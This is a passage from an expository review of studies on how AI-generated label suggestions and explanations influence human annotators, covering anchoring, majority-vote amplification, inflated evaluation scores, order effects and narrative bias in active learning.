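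The students also made many corrections. In the group with the fixed model, they changed "comment" (a tweet that mentions government measures without judging them) to "unrelated" 99 times. One such tweet was about Naomi Campbell travelling in a protective suit, and another joked that a Hamburg pub had finally got a working door lock. The word "measures" had probably triggered the model's label, and the students easily saw the mistake. They also changed 101 suggestions of "support" to "comment" or "unrelated", and found an opinion in 88 tweets that the model had marked as neutral.

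The researchers concluded that the students had stayed critical, and the corrections show that they weren't just clicking through. But the new tweets had no expert labels, so we can't count the wrong suggestions that students accepted. Experts had labelled the 60 control tweets, but the fixed model got only about two of those wrong, which left students few errors to catch. The researchers also excluded one student who had spent less than a second on each tweet and accepted nearly everything. That was sensible if they wanted a clean dataset, but it removed the clearest case of over-reliance from a group of seven.

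### Five annotators and one list of suggestions

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, found a much stronger effect. They used 200 excerpts from recorded conversations in New York about vaccines and community support during the pandemic. Five crowd workers read each excerpt and could tick any of 20 labels, such as "Family & Friends" (as an influence on a health decision) or "Mistrust or Skepticism" (of the vaccine). A label counted if at least three workers ticked it.

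One group worked without suggestions. The others saw labels from GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, in one of three forms: a line of text headed "Suggested tags", the same line headed "Suggested tags from AI", or coloured highlights on the options. The researchers repeated parts of the experiment with Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, and with conversations from Boston. In all, 410 people produced more than 7,000 annotations.

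The table gives the average share of a model's labels that the annotators also chose:

| Annotators who had to agree | GPT-4's labels, hidden | GPT-4's labels, shown | Llama's labels, shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% | 65% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% | 53% |
| 5 of 5 | 8% | 28–38% | 30% |

Showing people GPT-4's labels roughly doubled the share of those labels they endorsed at the usual threshold of three. Unanimous agreement was most common, at 38%, when the interface highlighted the suggestions.

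Individual annotators were more selective than the majority votes suggest. On average, they ticked between 30% and 54% of GPT-4's labels without seeing its suggestions, and between 65% and 78% after seeing them, so they still turned down at least a fifth. These ranges come from adding up how often at least one, two, three, four and five annotators ticked a suggested label, then dividing by five. The table gives only the last three figures, but the first two must each lie between the three-person figure and 100%.

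That is close to the German students' acceptance rate, which the researchers in that study took as a sign of independence. The tasks differ, so the similarity may be a coincidence. But Schroeder and colleagues also knew which labels people chose for each excerpt when unprompted.

The gap between individuals and majorities matters because many projects rely on majority votes to remove errors. Voting works when people make different mistakes, since three out of five are then unlikely to make the same one. A suggestion shown to all five pushes them the same way, and the vote magnifies its effect. If each annotator independently has a 45% chance of ticking a certain label, a majority will tick it about 41% of the time. If a suggestion raises each person's chance to 70%, the majority figure rises to 84%, and adding more annotators would widen the gap.

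Telling annotators the suggestions came from AI made little difference. The share of suggestions that a majority endorsed stayed within the same six-point range, and annotators rated the suggestions about equally helpful. This is weak evidence against automation bias, because annotators followed an unattributed list about as readily as one attributed to AI. But they may have guessed where the unattributed list came from, or assumed the researchers had written it, which would also have given it authority.

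### Slower, and more confident

Annotators who saw suggestions took longer, although Schroeder and colleagues had predicted that suggestions would save time. New York's unassisted group averaged 54 seconds per excerpt, compared with 78 for those who saw GPT-4's suggestions as text, 66 for those who saw highlights, and 91 for those who saw Llama's suggestions. However, everyone who saw suggestions also had to rate how helpful and accurate they were for each excerpt, which must have taken some of the extra time. Suggestions alone might still have saved a few seconds.

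Other projects do report saving time. In *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that experts extracting details from text adopted 60% of the details a model had found and finished 25% sooner. Searching a text for details probably takes longer than ticking a box, so there is more time to save.

In New York, annotators who saw suggestions also gave slightly to moderately higher ratings for their understanding of the task, their confidence in their answers, their grasp of the community's concerns and their ability to explain them. Suggestions can therefore raise confidence without any explanation, although in Cohen and colleagues' puzzle experiment confidence rose only with an explanation.

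It is unclear whether the extra confidence was justified. Schroeder and colleagues included questions that nearly everyone had answered the same way in a trial run, and people failed 11.6% of them, with no significant difference between the groups. That rules out a collapse in basic attention, but the questions were easy by design, so they wouldn't reveal a poorer grasp of the difficult labels.

### Similar labels or better ones

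The experiment measures how far the labels moved but not whether they got better, because the task has no single right answer. Two careful readers may disagree about whether someone who praises a church is describing "Trust, Rapport, & Relationships". Over-reliance usually means accepting wrong suggestions, but when both readings are defensible, nobody can say how many of the adopted suggestions were wrong.

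Some of the movement may have been an improvement. An annotator with 20 boxes will overlook some that apply, and if three of the five annotators overlook the same one, the label is lost. A suggestion can restore it. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels what sentences reveal about their speakers, describes an Italian remark that some dish didn't look vegetarian, which annotators had missed and the language model flagged. The unassisted crowd in New York was also an unreliable standard. Agreement between annotators was low to medium in a trial run, and the guide to the labels, as printed, uses a sentence about a church that helped someone find childcare as an example of fear of the virus.

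Other suggestions look like plain mistakes, even though the task is subjective. A screenshot of the interface shows a speaker praising a local organisation with the words "You come, you get jobs, a lot of places don't do that." GPT-4 suggested the label "Employers". The guide reserves that label for people whose workplace influenced a health decision, and the speaker doesn't mention a health decision.

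GPT-4's suggestions changed what a researcher would conclude about New Yorkers' vaccine decisions. The crowd that worked without suggestions found only four excerpts in which someone based the decision on data, making data the rarest of the three personal motives. The crowd that saw GPT-4's labels as text found 19, which put data level with wanting to get back to normal. A health department reading the second set of labels might reasonably decide to publish more statistics.

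### How assisted labels flatter the model

Another problem arises when researchers use assisted labels as ground truth to test the model that made the suggestions. The usual score for such a task is F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's labels that match the ground truth) with recall (the share of ground-truth labels that the model found). It equals twice the number of matches divided by the combined number of model and ground-truth labels, and ranges from 0 to 1.

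In an invented example, an unassisted crowd applies a label to 10 of 100 excerpts. Model A applies it to 20, including 6 of the crowd's 10, so its F1 against the crowd is 2 × 6 / (20 + 10), or 0.40. Model B applies it to 10, including 8 of the crowd's 10, so its F1 is 0.80.

Now a new crowd labels the same excerpts with model A's suggestions on the screen. It keeps the six that A and the first crowd had in common, accepts ten of A's 14 extra suggestions, and finds only two of the four that A missed, because nothing draws attention to them. The new ground truth has 18 labels, and A matches 16 of them. If B's eight matches all survive in the new set, and the crowd adds none of its other labels, the scores are:

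| | Labels applied | F1 on unassisted labels | F1 on labels assisted by A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Model B | 10 | 0.80 | 0.57 |

Neither model's answers have changed, but the worse model, A, now appears better. A team that used this test to choose between them would pick A, and if it also trained its next model on these labels, that model would learn A's mistakes.

The real increases were of similar size. GPT-4's average F1 across the 20 labels rose from 0.47 against the unassisted crowd's labels to 0.79 against labels from the crowd that saw its suggestions. Llama's also rose, from 0.44 to 0.79. The largest increase was GPT-4's on "Health Education & Support", from 0.20 to 0.76. The starting score was so low that GPT-4 was probably using the term differently from the annotators, who then adopted its meaning. For "Discussion of post-pandemic future", the score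 was 0.81 against both sets of labels.

These increases may be partly real. If adopting some of the suggestions corrected annotators' oversights, the unassisted labels understated how good the models were. But the score doesn't show which adopted suggestions corrected oversights and which introduced mistakes.

Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that nobody would recommend evaluating a model this way. It happens by accident, when a project has people review a model's output and then reports how often they approved. *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) shows how reasonable it can look to let annotators see the model's labels. Two annotators checked a language model's labels for the emotions in 40 short texts, and agreed with the model and with each other 70–80% of the time. When the researchers hid the model's labels, agreement fell only slightly but the work took about 50% longer, so they showed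 the labels again for the next 160 texts. The slight fall suggests that the labels didn't strongly influence these two people, but a trial this small could miss a fairly large effect.

In the German study, models trained on the assisted students' labels did at least as well on the expert-labelled tweets as a model trained on the unassisted students' labels. This may be because the suggestions passed the experts' knowledge on to the students, as Beck and colleagues concluded. But the suggestions came from a model trained on those same tweets, so a model trained on labels that drifted towards the suggestions should do well on the tweets even if the students learned nothing.

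Some newer projects try to avoid the problem. *WhoSaidIt* reveals the model's answer only after annotators have recorded their own. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), a method for historical documents, gives reviewers two conflicting model outputs instead of one suggestion to accept or reject, so no single answer acts as the anchor. But the method treats agreement between models as a sign of quality, and models can agree on a mistake. When Schroeder and colleagues scored Llama against GPT-4's labels, Llama got 0.62, well above what either model scored against people.

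### Figures with a right answer

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) used a task in which wrong suggestions are easy to count. (Jacob Beck, the lead author, is not the Tilman Beck who led the study of German tweets.) They showed 2,784 people tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each screen gave a figure "according to the AI", such as a firm's emissions from a certain source in 2020, and participants judged whether it was correct. The researchers had prepared the suggestions by hand, copying the kinds of error a language model had made on such tables.

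Each participant saw ten tables, each with a suggestion. The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong. The researchers scored participants on the other seven tables, where four of the suggestions were wrong. Because every participant saw suggestions, the study can't show how far a suggestion moves people from the answer they would have given alone. It tests what makes people more or less likely to accept a suggestion.

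Participants judged about 67% of the seven suggestions correctly. The researchers show the rates of missed errors and needless corrections only in a plot, but the other results allow a rough estimate. If each of the four kinds of error appeared once, people missed about a third of the errors. To reach 67% overall, they must also have rejected about a third of the correct suggestions.

| What differed | Missed errors | Needless corrections | Accuracy |
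|---|---|---|---|
| First three suggestions wrong, not right | No clear change | Slightly more, perhaps by chance | No clear change |
| Had to type the right figure when rejecting one | More | Fewer | 68%, against 66% |
| Chance of a bonus | No clear change | Slightly more, perhaps by chance | No clear change |
| More favourable view of AI | More | Fewer | Lower |

The lack of effect from the first three suggestions is a little surprising, since people should become more wary of a tool that fails three times in a row. They may have judged each table separately. Or they may have missed the early errors, which they could find only by checking the figures themselves, and so had no reason to become suspicious.

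The bonus was a weak test of motivation. It paid £0.75 to the most accurate tenth of participants, on top of £1.95 for the task. For someone with an average chance of winning, the bonus was worth 7.5 pence, or about 4% of the basic pay. A larger bonus might have failed too, as payment did in the wheel-of-fortune experiment, but this experiment provides little evidence about that.

### When correcting a mistake takes effort

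Half of the participants only had to mark a figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to type the correct one. Beck and colleagues expected the extra work to discourage corrections, and the second group did let more errors through. The researchers present this as a warning to anyone designing such a task.

Accuracy, however, rose slightly, from 66% to 68% (p = 0.028). Since people missed more of the four errors, they must have made fewer needless corrections to the three correct figures. For accuracy across all seven tables to rise by two points, needless corrections must have fallen by about five points, plus four-thirds of the rise in missed errors. If people missed three points more errors, for example, they made nearly nine points fewer needless corrections. The gain in accuracy disappeared once the researchers adjusted for people's age, attitudes and other characteristics, so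 it may not be real. But there is no sign that the extra work made people less accurate overall.

Laziness alone would explain fewer corrections of both kinds. Typing a figure may also work as a check, because someone who suspects a mistake has to go back to the table for the right number and may find that the suggested one was right. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

The researchers suggest having one group of annotators judge the suggestions and a second group correct those that the first group rejects. This removes the first group's reason to accept wrong suggestions, and the second group could also reverse needless rejections. Using two groups costs more. It would matter most when a large share of suggestions is wrong, as with items chosen by uncertainty sampling. If nearly all suggestions are right, discouraging corrections does little harm.

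### Sceptics

People's attitude to AI predicted their performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. A week before the task, some participants had answered six questions about AI and automation. Those with a less favourable view caught more of the errors and were more accurate. The researchers warn that AI developers, who probably like AI more than most people do, may be poor judges of its output.

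The sceptics also rejected more correct figures, which suggests they were partly just more inclined to reject any figure. That helped them here because four of the seven suggestions were wrong. Rejecting every figure without looking would score 57%, and accepting every figure would score 43%. If nine in ten suggestions had been right, the same inclination might have made the sceptics less accurate than the enthusiasts. The study shows that attitudes affect which mistakes people make, but it doesn't show that sceptics are better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones.

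The researchers also didn't assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may differ in other ways, such as being more careful with numbers. Over half of the participants hadn't taken the attitude survey, and their results resembled those of people who liked AI. A project that recruits crowd workers in the usual way should probably expect similar results.

### Which mistakes people catch

Whether participants caught an error depended far more on the kind of error than on anything the researchers varied. Participants caught 82% of figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of figures from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of those that broke a rule for what counts as a valid figure, although the rules were printed at the bottom of every screen. They spent about as long on tables with a wrong suggestion (54 seconds) as on tables with a right one (55 seconds), so mistakes didn't generally make them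 stop and think.

Participants did worst on a correct suggestion, which 79% of them rejected. The suggestion was one of two figures in a BlackBerry table for the emissions from purchased electricity, one based on the average for the local grid and the other on the firm's contracts. Only people who knew the difference could tell that the suggested figure was right. Simple anchoring can't explain this result, because people moved away from the model's answer. They seem to have relied on the table when they thought they could read it, and to have made mistakes when reading it took knowledge they lacked.

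An explanation might have helped with these tables or made matters worse. A note that a figure came from the 2019 column would have made a wrong year easy to spot, but people already caught most errors of that sort. A note that applied the rules correctly might have helped people get the BlackBerry figure right. But people mostly didn't notice when a figure broke the rules, and a note that misapplied them would have given them a reason to accept it. Neither the emissions study nor the two studies of text labelling showed annotators any reasons, so finding out how explanations affect them requires experiments that do.

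## Whether first impressions of a model persist

A model in training changes while people label data for it. An annotator who sees it make absurd mistakes on the first day may still distrust it after it has improved. If the model starts well, the annotator may keep accepting its suggestions after the items get harder.

The experiments described so far mostly concerned anchoring on an answer, which happens one item at a time. An annotator sees "below $80,000" next to a profile and moves towards that label. Annotators can also anchor on the model's quality, when their early opinion of it affects how readily they accept its later suggestions. Either kind of anchoring can happen without the other. In the income experiment, the group that trusted the early model least matched its labels most often.

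Annotators with an outdated opinion of a model can be less accurate because they trust it too little or too much. For example, an annotator might be right 65% of the time alone and accept a fixed share of the model's suggestions, unable to tell good ones from bad. If the model is right on 90% of items, accepting 90% of its suggestions gives 87.5% accuracy, while accepting only half, a habit left over from when the model was poor, gives 77.5%. If the model is right on only 50% of items, accepting 90% of its suggestions gives 51.5% accuracy, while accepting half gives 57.5%.

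Researchers test whether early opinions last by showing people the same items in different orders. Any resulting difference is an order effect. Psychologists call it a primacy effect if early experience counts for more than recent experience, and a recency effect if recent experience counts for more.

### Kitchen rules and a fallible search tool

Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, gave students a tool for searching 30 cooking videos. A student picked an action, an object and a location, and the tool sorted the videos into matches and non-matches. Students used it to decide whether the kitchen's staff followed nine rules, such as "Carrots are only cut on rectangular cutting boards". Four rules involved things the tool's model recognised reliably, four involved things it often missed or mistook, and one was an attention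 check. Some students saw the model's strengths first, and others saw its weaknesses first.

About half of the students also got explanations. When they opened a video, they saw which segments the model had used, the three activities it ranked most likely in each, and its confidence in each action, object and location. Everyone saw whether the model had classified the video as a match, so the design separates the effect of the explanation from that of the label. The analysis covered 110 people.

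Students who saw the model's strengths first misjudged more of the rules than those who saw its weaknesses first (p < 0.05). The error rates appear only in a plot, but the test statistic implies a gap of about half a standard deviation. Yet the students who saw the strengths first had a better idea of what the model could do. Those who saw the weaknesses first underestimated its accuracy on the things it recognised well, and were less sure of their estimates. For the things it recognised badly, the order made no detectable difference.

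The researchers conclude that a good first impression led to over-reliance, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the extra mistakes. Students who saw the weaknesses first reported using the explanations less, but the analysis treated three ratings from each of 54 people as 162 independent ratings, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The researchers found no effect of order on the number of searches recorded in the tool's logs. Fatigue could also have caused the extra mistakes, because students who saw the strengths first reached the hardest rules last.

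The researchers had expected explanations to weaken the effect of order, but found no sign of this in the errors. Explanations didn't significantly change the error rate, although students who had them made fewer searches per rule. Afterwards, all the students predicted whether the model would match particular video frames to particular searches. They were right 59.9% of the time with explanations and 60.1% without, where guessing would give 50%. Students with explanations were nevertheless more confident, most clearly among those who had seen the model's weaknesses first. That group was less confident than students who had seen the strengths first only when it had no explanations, so the explanations seem to have removed a justified doubt.

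### Errors people have to notice

An early error can lower someone's opinion of a model only if the person notices it. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) showed 111 people 40 photographs of insects and similar animals, each with a label and a highlighted region presented as a classifier's output. An entomologist had actually written the labels and highlighted the parts she would have used to identify each animal. Nineteen of the labels were right. Some people saw all the right labels first, and others saw all the wrong ones first. After every five photographs, they rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

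Order affected only the people who had taken at least a year of university courses in entomology. Those who saw the correct labels first began with high trust, which fell as errors appeared. Those who saw the wrong labels first began with low trust, which rose only slightly even though the last 19 labels were all correct. Of the 27 people in that group, eight wrote that their trust had increased, 11 that they strongly distrusted the system, and five that their trust had fallen. One person noticed that accuracy "got much better towards the end" but had given up on the system by then.

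The novices, most of them computing students, trusted the system and overestimated its accuracy in either order. They apparently missed too many errors to form a bad impression, and the same may be true of participants in the emissions experiment. This suggests that annotators who know little about the task are less likely to form a lasting bad impression of a weak model early on, but only because they don't realise how poor it is.

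However, these results concern trust, and participants in the insect task didn't have to supply a correct label. Everyone also saw the highlighted regions, so the study can't show whether the explanations contributed to the novices' trust. The explanations may have contributed, since an expert had chosen sensible regions even for the wrong labels.

### Opinions that drift while the model stays the same

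In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) had 153 people review a simulated face detector's results on three rounds of 30 photographs. The detector's accuracy rose from 70% to 90%, fell from 90% to 70%, or stayed at 80%, so everyone saw 18 errors in total. People noticed the trend, but it had no detectable effect on how much they trusted the detector at the end.

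People who had to fix errors by redrawing the boxes around faces did, however, trust the detector less and think it less accurate than people who only marked each result as right or wrong. The researchers suspected that fixing an error makes it more memorable. This finding now looks weaker. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) combined some of the earlier data with new participants, for a total of 107 people, and kept the detector's accuracy at 80%. Redrawing the boxes no longer had a significant effect on trust or on estimates of accuracy, though people who did it were more inclined to think the detector had got worse. Telling people that the detector was learning from their feedback made no significant difference.

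In the same experiment, people's estimates of the detector's accuracy fell between the first and third rounds, although the detector hadn't changed. But in two further experiments, with 144 crowd workers and 94 students, the estimates rose. The model in those experiments, which was also right 80% of the time, sorted textbook passages into history and computer science and highlighted the five words that had contributed most to each decision. The students also rated the highlighted words as more relevant in the last round than in the first, although the model hadn't improved and different students saw the passages in different orders.

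Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people may have adapted their own idea of the task to the model's reasoning. If so, explanations could draw annotators closer to a model as they label more items. But the five words may not be the cause, because everyone in the text experiments saw them, and sorting passages differs from finding faces in many other ways.

### When people correct the model's reasons

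In explanatory interactive learning, people correct the model's explanation as well as its label, to repair models that reach right answers for bad reasons. For example, a classifier might detect an illness in X-rays from a mark in the corner, because the hospital that uses that mark treats most of the sick patients. It would score well on X-rays from the same hospitals but poorly elsewhere.

As in active learning, the program picks items and retrains the model, but the annotator also marks errors in the explanation, such as a highlighted corner of the scan that should not have influenced the prediction. The program turns that correction into extra training examples, such as copies of the scan with the corner altered and the label unchanged, or into a mathematical constraint on the model.

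An annotator with a fixed opinion of the model could therefore harm it in two ways, by accepting bad labels and by accepting bad reasons. Pesenti and colleagues tested the second with 713 people. Participants saw blurred photographs, each containing one face, with a box that supposedly marked the part of the image that had led a classifier to detect the face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. The classifier was fictitious, and its boxes fitted the face exactly, covered a quarter of it, or missed it entirely.

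The researchers scored the quality of each correction from 0 to 1 by how much of the true position the person's final box covered. They measured agreement with the model by how much that box overlapped with the model's.

One experiment, with 359 people, tested for order effects within a single session of 40 images. The model placed 60% of its boxes correctly overall. Its accuracy rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed at 60% for a third. The other experiment, with 354 people, tested for order effects between sessions. In the first session, the model was right on 40%, 60% or 80% of images, depending on the group. The researchers then told participants that the model was being updated with users' feedback. After five seconds, everyone began the same second session, in which the model was right on 60% of images.

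| Measure | Poor model first | Steady model | Good model first |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Single session** | | | |
| Quality of corrections | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Agreement with wrong boxes on difficult images | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Rating of the model (1–7) | 3.06 | 3.11 | 3.13 |
| **Second of two sessions** | | | |
| Quality of corrections | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Quality of corrections to wrong boxes | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
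| Agreement with the model | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Rating of the model (1–7) | 3.38 | 3.43 | 3.34 |

Order hardly affected the quality of corrections in either experiment. Its clearest effect was within a single session, where people who saw the model's failures early agreed less with its wrong boxes, though only on difficult images. The researchers interpret this as a small primacy effect. It is larger than it looks in the table, because half of the wrong boxes covered a quarter of the face, so even perfect corrections would overlap with the wrong boxes by 0.125 on average. Seeing failures early reduced the overlap above that baseline by roughly two-fifths. People's ratings of the model didn't reflect this difference.

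The average also covers the whole session, so it doesn't show how long the early caution lasted. In the group whose model improved, 12 of the 16 wrong boxes came in the first half, while the model was still doing badly.

The two-session experiment is a better test of persistence, because everyone ended with the same images in the same order. By then, the groups no longer differed significantly in how much they agreed with the model or how they rated it. People whose model had improved corrected its wrong boxes slightly less well than the others, but the gap was one or two points out of 100, and the researchers warn that it may be noise.

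These results reduce the earlier worry about first impressions but don't eliminate it. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people may reset their expectations when they hear that a model has changed. But all the participants were told about the change, so the experiment can't show what happens when people aren't told. In active learning, a program may retrain the model after every label without notifying the labeler. If Pesenti and colleagues are right, announcing major updates would be an easy precaution.

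### Which experiment is closer to labelling

Checking the model takes more work in the kitchen experiment than in the blurred-face experiment. To be sure of a rule about carrots, a student might have to open many videos, and their opinion of the tool could affect how many they open. Someone correcting a box can look at the picture. That may be why a first impression changed the number of mistakes in the kitchen experiment but mattered in the blurred-face experiment only when the image was hard to read.

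The studies also measured different things. Nourani and colleagues counted wrong verdicts on rules but didn't record which of them came from accepting a false match. In the blurred-face task, the researchers knew the right position and the model's position for every image, so they could measure agreement with the model separately from quality.

The blurred-face experiments are closer to ordinary labelling than the kitchen study. Participants received one item at a time, confirmed or corrected the model's output, and couldn't choose what to inspect. The samples were also much larger. But everyone can recognise a face, so the experiments provide little evidence about annotators who lack task knowledge. And because the box was always present, they can't show how much it changed where people looked. A job that requires reading a long document to check one label may be more like the kitchen study.

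Only the kitchen study compared people who saw explanations with people who didn't. It found no evidence that explanations changed how much a first impression affected errors. But it had about 27 people in each of its four groups, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

### Errors that never reach the annotator

In these experiments, the researchers controlled when people saw the model's strengths and weaknesses. In active learning, the selection rule determines this, and it can give even a careful annotator a false picture of the model. Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020) call this narrative bias in *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning*. The annotator sees predictions and explanations only for the selected items, and judges the whole model by them. Uncertainty sampling selects items the model is unsure about, so it is unlikely to select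 those the model gets wrong with confidence.

For example, suppose a spam filter has to sort 1,000 messages:

- 600 are routine, and the filter handles them correctly and confidently.
- 100 are newsletters, about which it is unsure.
- 300 are genuine reminders from a hospital. The filter's few starting examples included a fraudulent message about an appointment, so it gives every reminder a 97% chance of being spam.

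Uncertainty sampling selects the newsletters. The filter is right on 10 of the first 20, learns from the corrections, and is then right on 45 of the next 50. It still gives the remaining newsletters probabilities of around 70%, so it is far less certain about them than about the reminders (0.88 bits of entropy against 0.19), and the program keeps selecting newsletters. The explanations also improve as the filter learns which words mark a newsletter people want.

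The annotator has now seen 70 predictions, and 55 of them (79%) were right. But the filter is right on only about 690 of the 1,000 messages (69%), because it gets every reminder wrong. The annotator has never seen a reminder, and the explanations contain no sign of the problem. A random sample of 50 messages would have included about 15 reminders.

In a follow-up, Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020), in *Machine Guides, Human Supervises*, propose a formula for the bias:

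narrative bias = (1/T) Σ L_t(x_t) − R_T

Here x_t is the item selected in round t, L_t(x_t) is the model's loss on it (a measure of how wrong the prediction was), T is the number of rounds, and R_T is the final model's expected loss over all the data. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the formula subtracts the model's true error rate from the error rate the annotator saw. For the spam filter, the result is 21% minus 31%, or about −10 percentage points, so the filter looks better to the annotator than it is.

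The bias can also make the model look worse than it is, because the model may do worse on the selected items than on everything else. The follow-up compared the model's scores on the selected items and on separate test data for 15 ordinary datasets. With uncertainty sampling, the model did worse on the selected items in 12 of them, including the census data used in the income experiment. This could be one reason why annotators in that experiment who saw only labels trusted the late model less than the early one.

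When the researchers planted clusters of confident errors in the same 15 datasets, uncertainty sampling made the model look better than it was in every dataset. The risk therefore depends on whether a model has large blind spots. A naive model may well have them, because its few starting examples can leave out whole kinds of item. In an artificial dataset with 25 clusters of rare items, after 140 rounds uncertainty sampling was still selecting points around the clusters the model had already learned.

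This work involved no human annotators, so it shows that the selected items can misrepresent a model, but not how much people believe what they see. In the insect study, the experts formed strong opinions from the first few labels, whereas the novices overestimated the system whatever they saw.

Popordanoska and colleagues propose showing annotators a summary of the whole model, such as a short list of rules, and letting them choose examples that contradict it. For the spam filter, one rule might be that messages containing "appointment" are spam, and anyone who gets appointment reminders would see the error at once. On the artificial dataset, this method produced a much better classifier than uncertainty sampling (an average F1 of 0.70 against 0.52). But the annotator was simulated, and it nearly always picked one of the worst rules and then found a real mistake among the examples that rule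 covered. A person would have to read the whole list and know enough about the task to recognise which rule was wrong.

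## Language-model explanations in text labelling, with and without the label

A language model can write its reasons for a label in ordinary sentences, so a project that uses one to suggest labels can add explanations with little extra work. Unlike the bars in the income experiment, these sentences may not describe how the model arrived at the label, because the model produces them as more text. An annotator can still treat the explanation as an argument about the item and check it against the item.

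On average, showing people a model's explanation may add little to the effect of showing them its label. Megagon Labs describes a 2024 experiment in which people labelled text with different amounts of help from a language model. When the model was right, more help made people more accurate. When it was wrong, seeing its label made them less accurate, with or without an explanation. The income experiment also found little average effect, but the effects on strong and weak annotators went in opposite directions.

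Both experiments looked at one label at a time. An explanation could also change the standard a person applies to every later item, which matters most when people are supposed to set the standard themselves.

### Teaching a model a personal standard

Many people now label text by writing a prompt, or set of instructions, for a language model. They read its labels, revise the prompt, and repeat until the results seem right, often without hand-labelled examples to check against. He, Naphade and Huang (2025), in *Prompting in the Dark*, tested how well this works and whether the model's explanations help. They built a spreadsheet tool in which the user describes the task and writes rules for each label. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, then labels a sample of texts, and the user corrects its labels and revises the rules.

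Twenty people, nearly all of them graduate students, used the tool to sort tweets about Covid-19 into five grades, from extremely negative to extremely positive. They had to make GPT-4o follow their own sense of sentiment, which varies a lot from person to person. Each completed at least four rounds. Everyone saw GPT-4o's labels, but only half could choose to see its explanations as well, so the design isolates the effect of the explanations.

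At the end, each person graded another 50 tweets by hand. The researchers treated these grades as that person's ground truth and scored every version of the instructions by how often GPT-4o gave the same grades when following that version.

| | Saw explanations (8 people) | Saw only labels (12 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the first instructions | 0.590 | 0.510 |
| Accuracy after four revisions | 0.563 | 0.547 |
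| Accuracy at the end of the session | 0.563 | 0.535 |
| People who had improved by the end | 2 | 7 |
| Kappa between people's own grades | 0.333 | 0.193 |

After four revisions of the instructions, average accuracy across all 20 people had risen only from 0.542 to 0.553, and ten people had worse instructions than at the start. Only two of the eight people who saw explanations improved their instructions, compared with seven of the 12 who saw only labels.

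They also changed the wording of their rules less from one round to the next (p = 0.031), although a measure of change in meaning showed no significant difference. Perhaps a label with a reason attached looks deliberate, so the user sees less to fix. One participant, however, said the explanations had given them ideas for changing the rules. Participants generally wanted the explanations, though some found them too long.

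### Small groups and a standard that could move

The difference between 2 in 8 and 7 in 12 could easily arise by chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.20). He and colleagues did find a significant upward trend in accuracy among people who saw only labels (p = 0.027). But it was one of eight trends they tested, and finding a trend in one group and not in the other doesn't show that the groups differ.

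The researchers assigned ten people to each group, but two people in the explanation group chose not to use the explanations, one from the start and the other after the first round. The analysis counts both among those who saw only labels. If both improved, then four of the ten people originally assigned explanations improved, compared with five of the ten assigned only labels. If neither did, the figures are two and seven. People who decline a model's explanations may also be more independent than most, which would make the group they joined look more independent too.

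The explanation group also started with a higher score, 0.590 against 0.510 for the others, and a group that starts high by luck tends to fall back. He and colleagues point out that people wrote their first instructions before they saw any explanations, so the explanations can't have improved those instructions. But the explanations could still have raised the score, because the ground truth came from grades that people gave at the end of the session, after several rounds of reading GPT-4o's reasons. If those reasons had drawn people's grades towards GPT-4o's, every version of the instructions would score higher, including the first. Later revisions would then have less to gain, because people's grades would already be closer to the model's.

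People who had read explanations agreed more with one another on the final 50 tweets, with an average kappa of 0.333 against 0.193, which fits this account. The researchers conclude that the explanations encouraged people to align with GPT-4o, although the goal was the reverse. People graded the final 50 tweets by hand, so the influence would have lasted beyond the tweets that GPT-4o had explained. Honeycutt and colleagues suspected a similar influence when students came to see a model's highlighted words as more relevant over time.

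However, the researchers report no significance test for the difference in kappa, and eight people may have had similar tastes. Even the higher kappa is low. But if the convergence is real, it defeats the purpose of the exercise, even though nobody may have made a mistake, because each person was meant to express their own standard.

The researchers had first planned a harder task. In a pilot, one participant used the tool to sort passages from academic abstracts into categories such as background, purpose and findings. The participant agreed with nearly every label and suggested no changes to the instructions. The researchers suspected that the abstracts were too specialised for most people to judge, so they switched to tweets. The pilot had only one participant, who may have agreed because GPT-4o's labels were right. But because of the switch, the main experiment used a task that everyone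 could do, so it did not test the combination of weak knowledge and persuasive reasons that seemed harmful in the income experiment.

### Reasons for a verdict that nobody sees

One way to keep people from copying a model's label is to show them its reasoning and hide the label. *Closing the Loop* tried this in 2023 with GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Eleven volunteers read the captions of 200 Instagram posts and decided whether each post was sponsored, meaning that the influencer had received money, free products or some other benefit for promoting something. Four of the volunteers were experts in advertising law, four had labelled data before, and three were new to it. Seven worked without explanations and eight worked with them; four did both.

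Each explanation listed a few key words and then gave a sentence or two of reasoning. The example that the researchers published describes a post with a fashion brand, a discount code and a link to a platform for paid partnerships, and describes the code as "indicating a partnership". Anyone who reads that knows which label the model chose. The researchers recognised this problem, so they measured how often the annotators' majority label matched the one they had hidden:

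| Annotators | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 85.5% | 90.5% |
| Legal experts (two different people in each column) | 77.5% | 92.0% |
| Other annotators | 81.0% | 88.5% |
| The four who did both | 78.5% | 87.0% |

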